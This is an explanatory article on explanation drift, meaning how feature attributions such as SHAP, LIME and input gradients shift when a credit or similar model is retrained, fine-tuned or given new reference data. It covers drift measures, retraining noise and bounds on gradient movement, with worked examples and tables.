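# How explanations of a model change when the model is updated, fine-tuned or given new data

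## What is explanation drift, and what causes it?

Feature attributions are scores for how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of its outputs. Explanation drift is any change in those scores between two versions of a model, two periods or two populations. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, illustrate it with a loan applicant. A lender rejects the application and gives low income as the main reason, so the applicant sets out to earn more. The lender then updates the model, and in the new version the main reason for rejection is the credit score. The applicant has acted on an explanation of a model the lender no longer uses, so the higher income may not help.

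Lenders routinely make such updates because the data behind a model go out of date. How much the resulting drift matters depends on its cause. The new version may really treat applicants differently, or the lender may only have changed the group it compares applicants with. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the scores are calculated.

### How explainers compute attributions

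An explainer is a method that computes attributions. Input gradients, LIME and SHAP appear throughout the research on drift.

An input gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input moves slightly while the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear image classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. They then approximate a deep network near a given image with a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and the absolute value of each is used as a score. The scores are computed without comparing the image to a blank or average input, and they do not sum to the output.

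LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an input as a list of components, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, each of which is present or absent. LIME randomly switches off some components to create variants of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The user chooses the measure of resemblance, which determines how wide a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Because the variants are random, a second run on the same model can return somewhat different scores, although Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise.

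SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes from game theory a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the team and the model's output is what they earn. Let v(S) be the output that one would expect from knowing only the features in the set S. With d features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

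φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features arrive in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature brings, over all orders of arrival.

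The SHAP values for an input sum to the model's output for that input minus its average output over the reference data, the sample of inputs against which the explainer measures each contribution. This property is called additivity, efficiency, completeness or local accuracy. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that every additive method needs a reference, whether or not its user states one.

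### Three causes of drift

An attribution depends on a model, an input and, for additive methods, a set of reference data. Changing any of these can change the attribution, even if the explainer stays the same.

The most obvious cause is a new model. A lender can retrain, which means training a new version from scratch, or fine-tune, which means continuing to train from the old version's weights. Either way, a different function now scores the same applicant. Retraining can change the function even when the data is identical, because training usually starts from random values.

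Attributions also change when the inputs change and the model does not. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the term for one case of this, in which a fixed model's attributions on new data follow a different distribution from its attributions on the training data. A lender might see this when it starts to receive applications from another region. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images imperceptibly and the network kept its predicted label, but the attributions moved to quite different parts of the picture. They searched for such alterations, so their result shows that this is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

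Changes in the reference data are easier to overlook. Sarpong and Commey give a model that multiplies two features, and an input of (1, 1), for which the output is 1. They explain it with Integrated Gradients, an additive method that accumulates the input gradient along a straight line from a reference point to the input. From a reference of (0, 0), the method credits each feature with one half, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change. From a reference of (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the second receives all the credit. Both explanations are correct and the model is the same, but they compare the input with different references. This matters for any system that runs for years, because an operator may have to update the reference as conditions change, as Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in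 Evolving Data Streams*.

A change in the world usually causes all this, and statisticians have their own terms for such changes. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the rate at which borrowers with a given record repay. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, a definition that *Shift Happens* (2021) takes from earlier work by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(Y|X).

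Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Haug and colleagues divide this into "real" drift, a change in P(Y|X), and "virtual" drift, a change in P(X). Mougan and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for changes in the inputs that go beyond shifts in single features.

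*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But rising wages are covariate shift only if a borrower on a given salary still repays as reliably as before. If prices have risen too, the same salary may offer less security, in which case P(Y|X) has changed as well.

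The narrow sense of concept drift is more useful for explanations because covariate shift and concept drift affect attributions differently. Covariate shift changes the inputs immediately, and it changes the reference data once the lender recomputes them. Concept drift changes the attributions only when the lender trains the model on the new outcomes. Until then, if the applicants and the reference data stay the same, so do the attributions, no matter how poorly the model now predicts repayment.

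Covariate shift can also change explanations by changing what the model learns in training. Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on an artificial data stream in batches of 250 observations. When only P(X) changed, the classifier's learned boundary still moved, and its average SHAP values changed with it.

### A linear example

A model with two features can show the causes working together. Suppose a lender computes a risk score as the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a higher risk score makes rejection more likely. The first feature, x₁, is how far the applicant's credit score falls below a benchmark, and x₂ is the equivalent shortfall in income. Both are in standardised units.

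For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP values take a simple form:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the mean of feature i in the reference data. Learning one feature changes the expected output by the same amount whichever other features one already knows, so averaging over the orders of arrival makes no difference.

Suppose an applicant has x = (1, 3), the weights are (2, 1) and the reference means are (0, 0). The expected score is 0 if neither feature is known, 2 if only the credit shortfall is known, 3 if only the income shortfall is known, and 5 if both are known. The Shapley formula then assigns ½(2 − 0) + ½(5 − 3) = 2 to credit and ½(3 − 0) + ½(5 − 2) = 3 to income, so income is the main reason for the high score.

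The lender now fine-tunes the model, and the weights become (3, 1). Later, it recomputes the reference means from recent applicants, whose incomes average 2 below the benchmark.

| Stage | Weights | Reference means | Output | Average output | Attributions (credit, income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | (2, 3) |
| After fine-tuning | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | (3, 3) |
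| With new reference means | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | (3, 1) |

Additivity holds in every row. (The base value in the last row is the average output, 2. Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept in its place, which is correct only when the weighted reference means sum to zero.)

The ranking has reversed, though the applicant and the weight on income are the same. The delta attribution, which is the new attribution minus the old one for the same input, is (1, −2). The change in the model caused the 1, and the change in the reference data caused the −2. If the lender had recomputed the means and left the model alone, the attributions would have been (2, 1), and the ranking would still have reversed.

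This affects what the applicant should do. Closing the income gap lowers the risk score by 3 under both the old and new versions, while closing the credit gap lowers it by 2 under the old version and 3 under the new one. Income looks less important in the last row only because other applicants have become poorer, so an applicant who has set out to earn more still benefits as much as before. The loan example from Meyer and colleagues depends on the other kind of drift, in which the model's treatment of income changes.

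Input gradients would give yet another result. They equal the weights, so they are (2, 1), then (3, 1), then (3, 1) again. They change with the fine-tuning but not with the new reference means, and they rank credit first from the beginning.

Haug and colleagues infer from additivity that if the output for some input changes, the average output or at least one attribution must change too. In the second row, the output rises by 1 and the average stays at 0, so the attributions must rise by a total of 1. But drift and changed outputs can occur separately. An update that added 1 to every applicant's score would raise the average by 1 and leave the attributions at (2, 3), even if it pushed some applicants over the threshold for rejection. Conversely, weights of (3, ⅔) with the original reference means would keep this applicant's score at 5 but change the attributions to (3, 2).

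The assumption of independence matters here because incomes and credit scores tend to move together. An explainer can fill in an unknown feature with values drawn from the reference data at large, or with values that typically accompany the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The first method keeps the formula above. Under the second, if the reference data are jointly normal, with equal spread in both features and a correlation of 0.5, the original attributions are (0.75, 4.25) instead of (2, 3), with the same weights, means and applicant. A change in how the features vary together can therefore cause drift even when the distribution of each feature stays the same.

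### Measuring the change

Researchers usually condense two sets of attributions into one number, and different numbers pick up different changes.

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Between (2, 3) and (3, 1) it is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. Meyer and colleagues use it to compare gradients before and after an update. It does not distinguish a change of scale from a change of pattern. If every score doubled, from (2, 3) to (4, 6), the distance would be √13, or about 3.61. That is larger than the distance from (2, 3) to (3, 1), which reverses the ranking, even though doubling keeps each feature's rank and share of the total.

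Spearman rank correlation ignores size and compares only the order of the features. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. For the reversal above, δ is 1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and ρ = 1 − 12/6 = −1. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) defines "explanation drift" itself as 1 − ρ, averaged over a fixed set of texts and computed between successive passes through the training data. That is a narrower use of the term than the one given at the start.

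Rank correlation gives trivial features as much weight as important ones. If four features have attributions of 5, 3, 0.2 and 0.1, swapping the top two gives ρ = 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only swapping the top two would change the explanation an applicant receives. Some monitoring systems use nDCG, a ranking score that gives more weight to the top of the list.

Features with a score of exactly zero distort the measure further. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that Integrated Gradients attributions for a trained network and for the same network with random weights were almost perfectly rank-correlated, which would make the method useless for detecting a changed model. *A Note about Local Explanation Methods* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply from two of the method's inventors, traced the result to the way the correlation had been computed. The images were handwritten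 digits on black, the reference was a black image, and a pixel that matches the reference scores zero under any network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, and these shared zeros push ρ towards 1. The earlier analysis had also used absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they used absolute values but only the non-black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, which they attribute to the method multiplying both sets of scores by pixel brightness. The reply covers only one explainer and one set of simple images, but it shows that a poorly chosen measure can show almost no drift between a trained network and a random one.

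Top-k overlap is closest to how people read explanations. It takes the k features with the largest absolute scores in each version and reports the fraction that the two lists share. In interviews reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the selection with gradients of (−0.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3), whose top two are the second and fourth features. If a new version gave (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), the top two would be the same and the overlap would be 2/2 = 1, even though the second feature would now push the output up instead of down.

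Of the 25 data scientists, 19 said they also watch this direction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another. Sign agreement, a stricter measure, counts a shared feature only if its sign also matches, and here it gives 1/2. Overlap also depends on the number of features available. Two top-five lists drawn from six features must share at least four, so their overlap cannot fall below 0.8.

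Krishna and colleagues built their measures to compare different explainers on the same prediction. Of their 25 interviewees, 24 said that raw scores from different explainers are not comparable, which rules out Euclidean distance for that purpose. Drift research compares explanations from the same explainer, so it can use distances if the output scale and the reference data have stayed the same.

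### Stability and fidelity

All these numbers measure stability, or how similar attributions remain when the model or the data change. Meyer and colleagues use "stability" only when the model changes, and "robustness" when the model is fixed and the input changes. They add that the literature does not distinguish the two terms consistently.

Fidelity is how well an attribution identifies the features that drive the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues say an explanation has local fidelity if it matches how the model behaves near the input. One way to test this is to replace the highest-scoring features and measure how much the output changes. Additivity does not guarantee fidelity. After the fine-tuning in the example, scores of (6, 0) would also sum to the correct total, but income would wrongly get a score of zero. Haug and colleagues, however, list "local fidelity" as one of the names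 for additivity, so the term's meaning varies between papers.

An explainer that returned the same scores for every model would be perfectly stable but have no fidelity. One that still reported (2, 3) after the fine-tuning would look stable on all the measures above, but it would be wrong, because the credit shortfall now adds 3 to the risk score. Meyer and colleagues argue for stability because an explanation that survives retraining is likely to remain actionable for longer. That holds only if the explanation is faithful to both the old and new versions of the model. When an update changes how the model treats income, a faithful explainer has to show some drift.

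## How much do attributions change when a model is simply retrained?

Suppose a lender retrains its model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. The new model will usually be about as accurate as the old one, but its attributions will often differ. The spread of attributions among such models is called retraining noise. An update on new data produces this noise as well as any drift the data cause, so a drift score is hard to interpret until the lender knows how large the noise is.

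### Why equally accurate models have different attributions

Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so many different functions can have the same accuracy. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, call this model indeterminacy, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine a single model.

When features are correlated, two models can give similar predictions but different attributions. Suppose the credit and income shortfalls from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.95, and that one model weights them (2, 1) and another (1, 2). The models' risk scores differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a standard deviation of only 0.32, compared with about 3 for the scores. For an applicant at (1.5, 1.4), the scores are 4.4 and 4.3. With reference means of zero, the SHAP values are (3, 1.4) under the first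 model and (1.5, 2.8) under the second, so the main reason for a rejection switches from credit to income. It is hard to tell from the data which model is right, because the scores differ substantially only for people with a large shortfall in one feature and a small one in the other, and the data contain few such people.

Brunet and colleagues work out the general case for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They take every set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum and ask how far a single weight can vary. If the features are independent, the weight of feature k can lie anywhere in an interval of width

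2√[ε / (σₖ² + α)],

where σₖ² is the feature's variance and α is the strength of the penalty. A positive correlation between two features widens the interval. For two standardised features with correlation r and no penalty, the width comes to 2√[ε / (1 − r²)]. At a correlation of 0.95 this is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be for independent features, and at 0.99 about 7 times. If the interval includes zero, two nearly optimal models can give the feature opposite signs.

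The interval covers every model that is good enough, including models that training won't produce. Ridge regression has a single best set of weights, and training that runs to convergence reaches it from any seed. A neural network has many sets of weights with nearly the same loss, and the seed influences which one training reaches.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients. Their proof starts with a classifier that approves applicants with a positive score, and any unrelated function that is bounded and reasonably smooth. They add a constant to the function in each region of approvals to make it positive, and subtract a constant in each region of rejections to make it negative. Constants do not affect gradients, so the result has the labels of the original classifier and the gradients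 of the unrelated function, except in a thin strip along the boundary. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training tends to produce them. It also covers only models that agree on labels. If two models gave every input the same score, they would be the same function, and a deterministic explainer would give them the same attributions.

### How large the noise is

Black and colleagues also measured the noise in practice. They trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights. In a second set of runs, they left out a single training example instead. They drew 24 networks at random and compared the input gradients for the same test input across all 276 pairs. As a baseline, they compared the gradients of unrelated inputs within one network. The table gives the average overlap between the top five features.

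| Dataset | Unrelated inputs, one model | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that two German Credit models shared 1.35 of their top five features on average. Agreement was worse on Seizure, where two networks' explanations of the same input were no more similar than one network's explanations of two unrelated inputs. Networks trained on these data are about 97% accurate, so high accuracy does not indicate low noise. In every row, changing the seed moved the gradients more than removing one training example did.

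These figures are for gradients and may not hold for SHAP. Brunet and colleagues measured SHAP values on three datasets, covering missed credit card payments, serious delinquency on loans and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings, then trained the best one 100 times with different seeds. They explained the predictions for 1,000 held-out applicants, using the same reference inputs and random samples for every model so that neither could cause differences in the SHAP values.

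Switching from one version to another changed the set of top three features, or the sign of at least one of them, for 51% of credit card applicants, 36% of loan applicants and 43% of insurance applicants. The chance that a top-three feature reversed its sign was lower, at 2.3%, 2.4% and 0.2% respectively. For the top five, it was 9.3%, 10.4% and 0.6%. A new seed mostly changed which features ranked highest, and only occasionally whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

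These rates depend on the explainer's settings. For the same 100 models, the top-three sets on the credit card data differed 72% of the time instead of 51% when Brunet and colleagues used a single average applicant as the reference. A lender therefore cannot apply a noise level from a published study to its own system.

Lenders often adjust a model's design and settings when they update it, which makes attributions vary more. Brunet and colleagues also compared the best 36 of the 1,224 models from their initial search, which differed in settings as well as seeds. On the credit card data, the sets of top-three features differed 79% of the time, and a top-three feature reversed its sign 36.5% of the time.

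Unstable predictions did not reliably indicate unstable explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, how much the models' risk predictions for an applicant differed had almost no correlation with how much their explanations differed. On the loan data, the correlation was weak to moderate.

In a 2026 preprint, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues studied where the noise comes from. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, new starting weights generally reduced the overlap between attributions most. On two image datasets the three sources differed less, but the image networks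 also had a different design, so either the images or the design could be the reason. Choosing only the most accurate networks did not help much with images, as the overlap stayed nearly flat when the permitted gap in accuracy shrank from 3 percentage points to 0.1.

How much attributions change also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), another preprint, compared SHAP rankings between models that made the same predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.83 between linear models, 0.72 between tree-based models and 0.55 between neural networks. It was 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model, so retraining a neural network changed the ranking almost as much as replacing it with a tree-based model.

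In a separate experiment, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost, a tree-based method, on the same data with new seeds and found that the attributions had a correlation of exactly 1 between runs. The preprint presents this as proof that training randomness explains none of the disagreement between model types. But by default, XGBoost uses every row and every feature to build each tree, so changing the seed does not change the model. A lender that used this comparison to estimate retraining noise would find none, and would treat any later drift in attributions as meaningful.

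The explainer can also add noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP explanations can differ substantially between runs on one fixed model. Running the explainer twice on the same model measures this noise, and reusing the same random samples, as Brunet and colleagues did, keeps it out of the comparison between models.

### The stability principle

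When a result depends on arbitrary choices, Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, ask that the conclusion remain acceptably consistent under appropriate changes to the data or the model. A change is appropriate if knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose can justify it. They name random starting values as a natural change to try, and include the attribution maps of image networks among the results to check. Their procedure first discards models that predict poorly, then recomputes the result for each remaining model and reports the spread.

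A lender could make its explanations look stable by trying only mild changes. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of changes is subjective, and they say analysts should document and defend it so that others can dispute it.

Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that fails this check may still be faithful to its own model. But it doesn't support broader conclusions, such as that income has become more important among this year's borrowers. A lender who says that new data changed the attributions is drawing a broader conclusion of this kind, so the claim should hold when the model is retrained with different seeds.

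### Testing an update against the noise

A lender can check this in four steps:

1. Fix the test inputs, the reference data, the explainer's settings and the drift measure.
2. Train several models on the old data with different seeds, and drop any that are too inaccurate to deploy.
3. Compute the drift score for every pair of these models.
4. Compute the score between the new version and each old model, and see whether it exceeds the scores from step 3.

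The following numbers are invented. The lender has five old models, A to E, and currently uses A. The drift score is 1 minus the rank correlation, averaged over the same 1,000 applicants. The last two columns show two possible updates.

| | B | C | D | E | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| B | – | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
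| C | – | – | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| D | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| E | – | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The first update is 0.30 from the model in use, but two of the ten pairs of old models are farther apart. The update's average distance from the other five models is 0.304, which is less than model E's 0.308, so the lender has no grounds for saying that the new data changed the attributions. The second update is at least 0.49 from every old model, while no two old models are more than 0.34 apart.

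Even the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the new data made no difference, the update would be one of six models from the same process, so it would lie farthest from the others one time in six by chance. To reduce that to one in twenty, the lender would need 19 old models. Training several models on the new data as well would require fewer models in total. With five old models and five new ones, there are 126 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five, so the split between old and new data would be the most clearly separated by chance only once in 126 times.

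The comparison models should vary in the same ways as the update. Changing only the seed does not capture chance differences in which borrowers are in the data, so a lender that wants to know whether borrowers have changed should also resample the old records for each model. Resampling also solves the XGBoost problem. If the lender fine-tunes instead of retraining, the new version tends to stay closer to the old weights. Models trained from scratch would then overstate the noise, and it is better to continue training the old version on old data several times. Meyer and colleagues keep the starting weights the same when they retrain on shifted data because attributions vary with the seed, so their drift figures leave out most of this noise.

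Some lenders may prefer to reduce the noise. Black and colleagues averaged the gradients of several networks and found that the averages agreed more closely as they added networks. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing the spread with any such average, which can hide strong disagreement among its members. A lender that deploys averaged models has to compare one group of models with another in the test, which multiplies the number of models it must train.

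The networks in these studies are small enough to train a few dozen times, though SHAP adds to the computation because each explanation can take orders of magnitude more than a prediction. For the largest models, even a second training run may be too expensive. Organisations that adapt a model built by someone else usually also lack the original data and training code. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), which applies Yu and Kumbier's framework to large medical models, describes these models' early development as opaque. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model can repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, but this measures only the noise from fine-tuning, not from the original training.

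## How far does training on shifted data move attributions?

Most updates bring new data as well as new random choices. To study the data's contribution, Meyer and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far input gradients can move when someone fine-tunes a neural network on slightly shifted data, then measured the movement on three tabular datasets. The derivation first limits how much the shifted data can change the weights, then how much that change can move the gradients.

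### From data to weights

The derivation needs a distance between the old and new training data. To measure it, Meyer and colleagues pair each old record with a new one so that the total distance between paired records is as small as possible. If the old incomes are 1 and 3 and the new ones are 3.2 and 1.1, the best pairing matches 1 with 1.1 and 3 with 3.2, for a total of 0.3.

In the main text of Meyer and colleagues' paper, this distance covers only the inputs. If the same applicants applied again but repaid differently, the distance would be zero, even though this is concept drift and could change the model considerably. The proof in the supplement avoids this problem by including the outcome in each record. It also averages the distances instead of adding them.

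Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty γ‖θ‖², where θ is the list of the network's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is called weight decay, and it pulls the weights towards zero. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after the update, Theorem 1 states that

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C.

Here d is the distance between the datasets, and L is a Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit change in a training record. C is small if the models fit their respective datasets about equally well.

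The proof starts with the old weights, whose loss on the new data can exceed their loss on the old data by at most L × d. Fine-tuning can therefore remove only about that much loss. Near the new minimum, the proof treats the loss as a bowl that rises at least as steeply as the penalty, so weights at a distance r from the minimum have an excess loss of at least γr². Since the old weights' excess loss is at most about L × d, their distance from the new minimum is at most about √(L × d / γ).

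Meyer and colleagues assume that the loss is locally quadratic and that each dataset has a single minimum, which training reaches. Neural networks break the second assumption, as the effects of changing the seed show. The proof also requires that the loss without the penalty not curve downward at the new minimum. Meyer and colleagues infer this from the optimality of the new weights, but optimality guarantees it only for the loss with the penalty included. Logistic regression meets this requirement, but a deep network may not.

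### From weights to gradients

Suppose the weights move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. The gradient for a given applicant then changes by at most its average rate of change along the line multiplied by the line's length. Meyer and colleagues state this bound as Lemma 1, for the average over all inputs. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so the rate is 1. When the lender in the earlier example fine-tuned from (2, 1) to (3, 1), the weights and the gradient both moved by 1.

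Theorem 2 limits the rate for a network with one hidden layer and inputs that follow a standard normal distribution. The rate is at most

‖θ‖ + β × φ(θ),

averaged over the weights along the line. The path norm φ(θ) multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, squares the products, adds them and takes the square root. β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs.

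Curvature matters because the slope of the activation function determines how strongly a unit passes on a change in its inputs. If the function bends sharply, a small change in the weights can move an applicant from a flat part to a steep one. ReLU, a common activation function, has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it, so its curvature at the corner is infinite and Theorem 2 sets no limit. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and a lower β makes its bend gentler.

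Multiplying the two limits gives a limit on how far the gradients move. It falls when the data shift less, weight decay is heavier, the old model is less sensitive to its inputs, or the activation function is smoother. The gradients can move much less than the limit allows, and lowering it does not necessarily reduce their movement. Meyer and colleagues offer these limits as a qualitative guide to training choices, so they cannot be used to certify the explanations of a particular new version.

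### How far weights and gradients moved

The experiments used networks with five layers of 50 units. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,928 records and 18 features for predicting whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC has 9,871 applications for home equity credit and 23 features. Adult has 32,561 people and, in this version, six features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000.

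For WHO, Meyer and colleagues trained the old model on data from before 2012 and the new model on all years. For HELOC and Adult, they created a shift by adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs. They averaged the results over ten trials. The table shows the average attribution movement on WHO, measured as Euclidean distance.

| Network | Weights, fine-tuning | Gradients, fine-tuning | Weights, retraining | Gradients, retraining |
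|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10, γ = 0.001 | 1.37 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5, γ = 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.070 | 1.97 | 0.076 |

Heavier weight decay and lower curvature both reduced the movement, as the theory predicts, but not by the amounts the formula gives. If the other terms stayed the same, multiplying γ by ten would divide the main term of Theorem 1 by about 3.2, but the weight movement fell by a factor of 1.6 under fine-tuning and 2.0 under retraining. Without weight decay the bound is infinite, yet the weights moved only slightly farther than at γ = 0.001.

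The changes reduced accuracy only slightly. After retraining on all years, the WHO networks classified between 92.5% and 93.7% of test records correctly. On the older data, the smoothest softplus network was somewhat less accurate (91.5%) than the ReLU network with the same weight decay (93.9%).

Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning over retraining where possible. At γ = 0.001, retraining moved the weights more than twice as far as fine-tuning did (3.50 versus 1.53). The difference was smaller for the gradients (0.150 versus 0.122), and their ranges overlap. At γ = 0.01, retraining moved the gradients less than fine-tuning did. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute similar functions, for instance if their hidden units are in a different order.

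The two experiments also differed in how long the models trained. In the fine-tuning experiment, the old WHO model trained for 4,000 passes through the data and the new one for another 1,000. In the retraining experiment, each model trained for 80. Since longer training made explanations less stable in the researchers' other tests, the table may understate the benefit of fine-tuning. Measuring that benefit would require an experiment with matched training schedules.

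### Whether the top features stayed the same

Applicants see a short list of reasons, so Meyer and colleagues also compared the top features before and after retraining. They adapted three scores from Brunet and colleagues:

- Sign Agreement (SA), as before, is the fraction of the top k features that both lists share with the same sign.
- Consistent Direction of Contribution (CDC) is 1 if every feature in either list has the same sign in both models, and 0 otherwise.
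- Signed-Set Agreement (SSA) is 1 if the lists contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the attributions change from (−0.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3) to (−0.1, −0.4, 0.35, 0.3). The top two features were the second and fourth and are now the second and third. SA is 1/2, CDC is 1 because no sign has changed, and SSA is 0.

The researchers applied these scores to four explainers. Saliency is their name for plain input gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input. LIME was described earlier. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature sets, filling in absent features with values from the reference data. The table gives average top-five scores for ReLU networks with γ = 0.001. The noise added to HELOC and Adult had a standard deviation of 0.1.

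| Explainer | HELOC SA | HELOC CDC | HELOC SSA | WHO SSA | Adult SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On HELOC, only 1% of applicants kept the same five features with the same signs under saliency. SSA is demanding because replacing one feature lowers it as much as replacing all five. The SA of 0.55 means that, on average, 2.75 of the five stayed the same. The higher Adult scores do not show that those models are more stable, because Adult has only six possible sets of five features, compared with 33,649 for HELOC.

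SmoothGrad's lists of five features matched for 90% of HELOC applicants. For the other 10%, the scores imply that only about two of the five features stayed on the list with the same sign.

SmoothGrad is stable partly because it averages the model's slope over altered copies of an applicant, and small bends that differ between two models tend to cancel out in the average. If the copies are spread widely enough, every applicant gets almost the same explanation, which would be very stable but would reveal little about any one decision. Meyer and colleagues measured stability and not fidelity, so their results do not show that SmoothGrad gives better reasons. A position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), argues that any claim of stable explanations should name the attribution method, because otherwise readers may mistake the method's behaviour for the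 model's.

### Smaller gradients are not always more stable

Weight decay shrinks weights, and smaller weights usually mean smaller gradients. The distance between two sets of gradients then falls, even if their pattern changes as much as before. For example, two linear models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank the features in opposite orders, and the distance between their gradients is 1.41. Dividing all the weights by 50 reduces that distance to 0.028, but the rankings are still opposite. If the decision thresholds are also divided by 50, every decision stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

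The agreement scores do not depend on scale, so they can be used to test for this. The supplement gives them for each WHO network after retraining, and its saliency scores match the main paper's top-three results.

| Network | Gradient movement | Saliency SSA | LIME SSA | Kernel SHAP SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, γ = 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
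| ReLU, γ = 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Softplus, β = 10, γ = 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Softplus, β = 5, γ = 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

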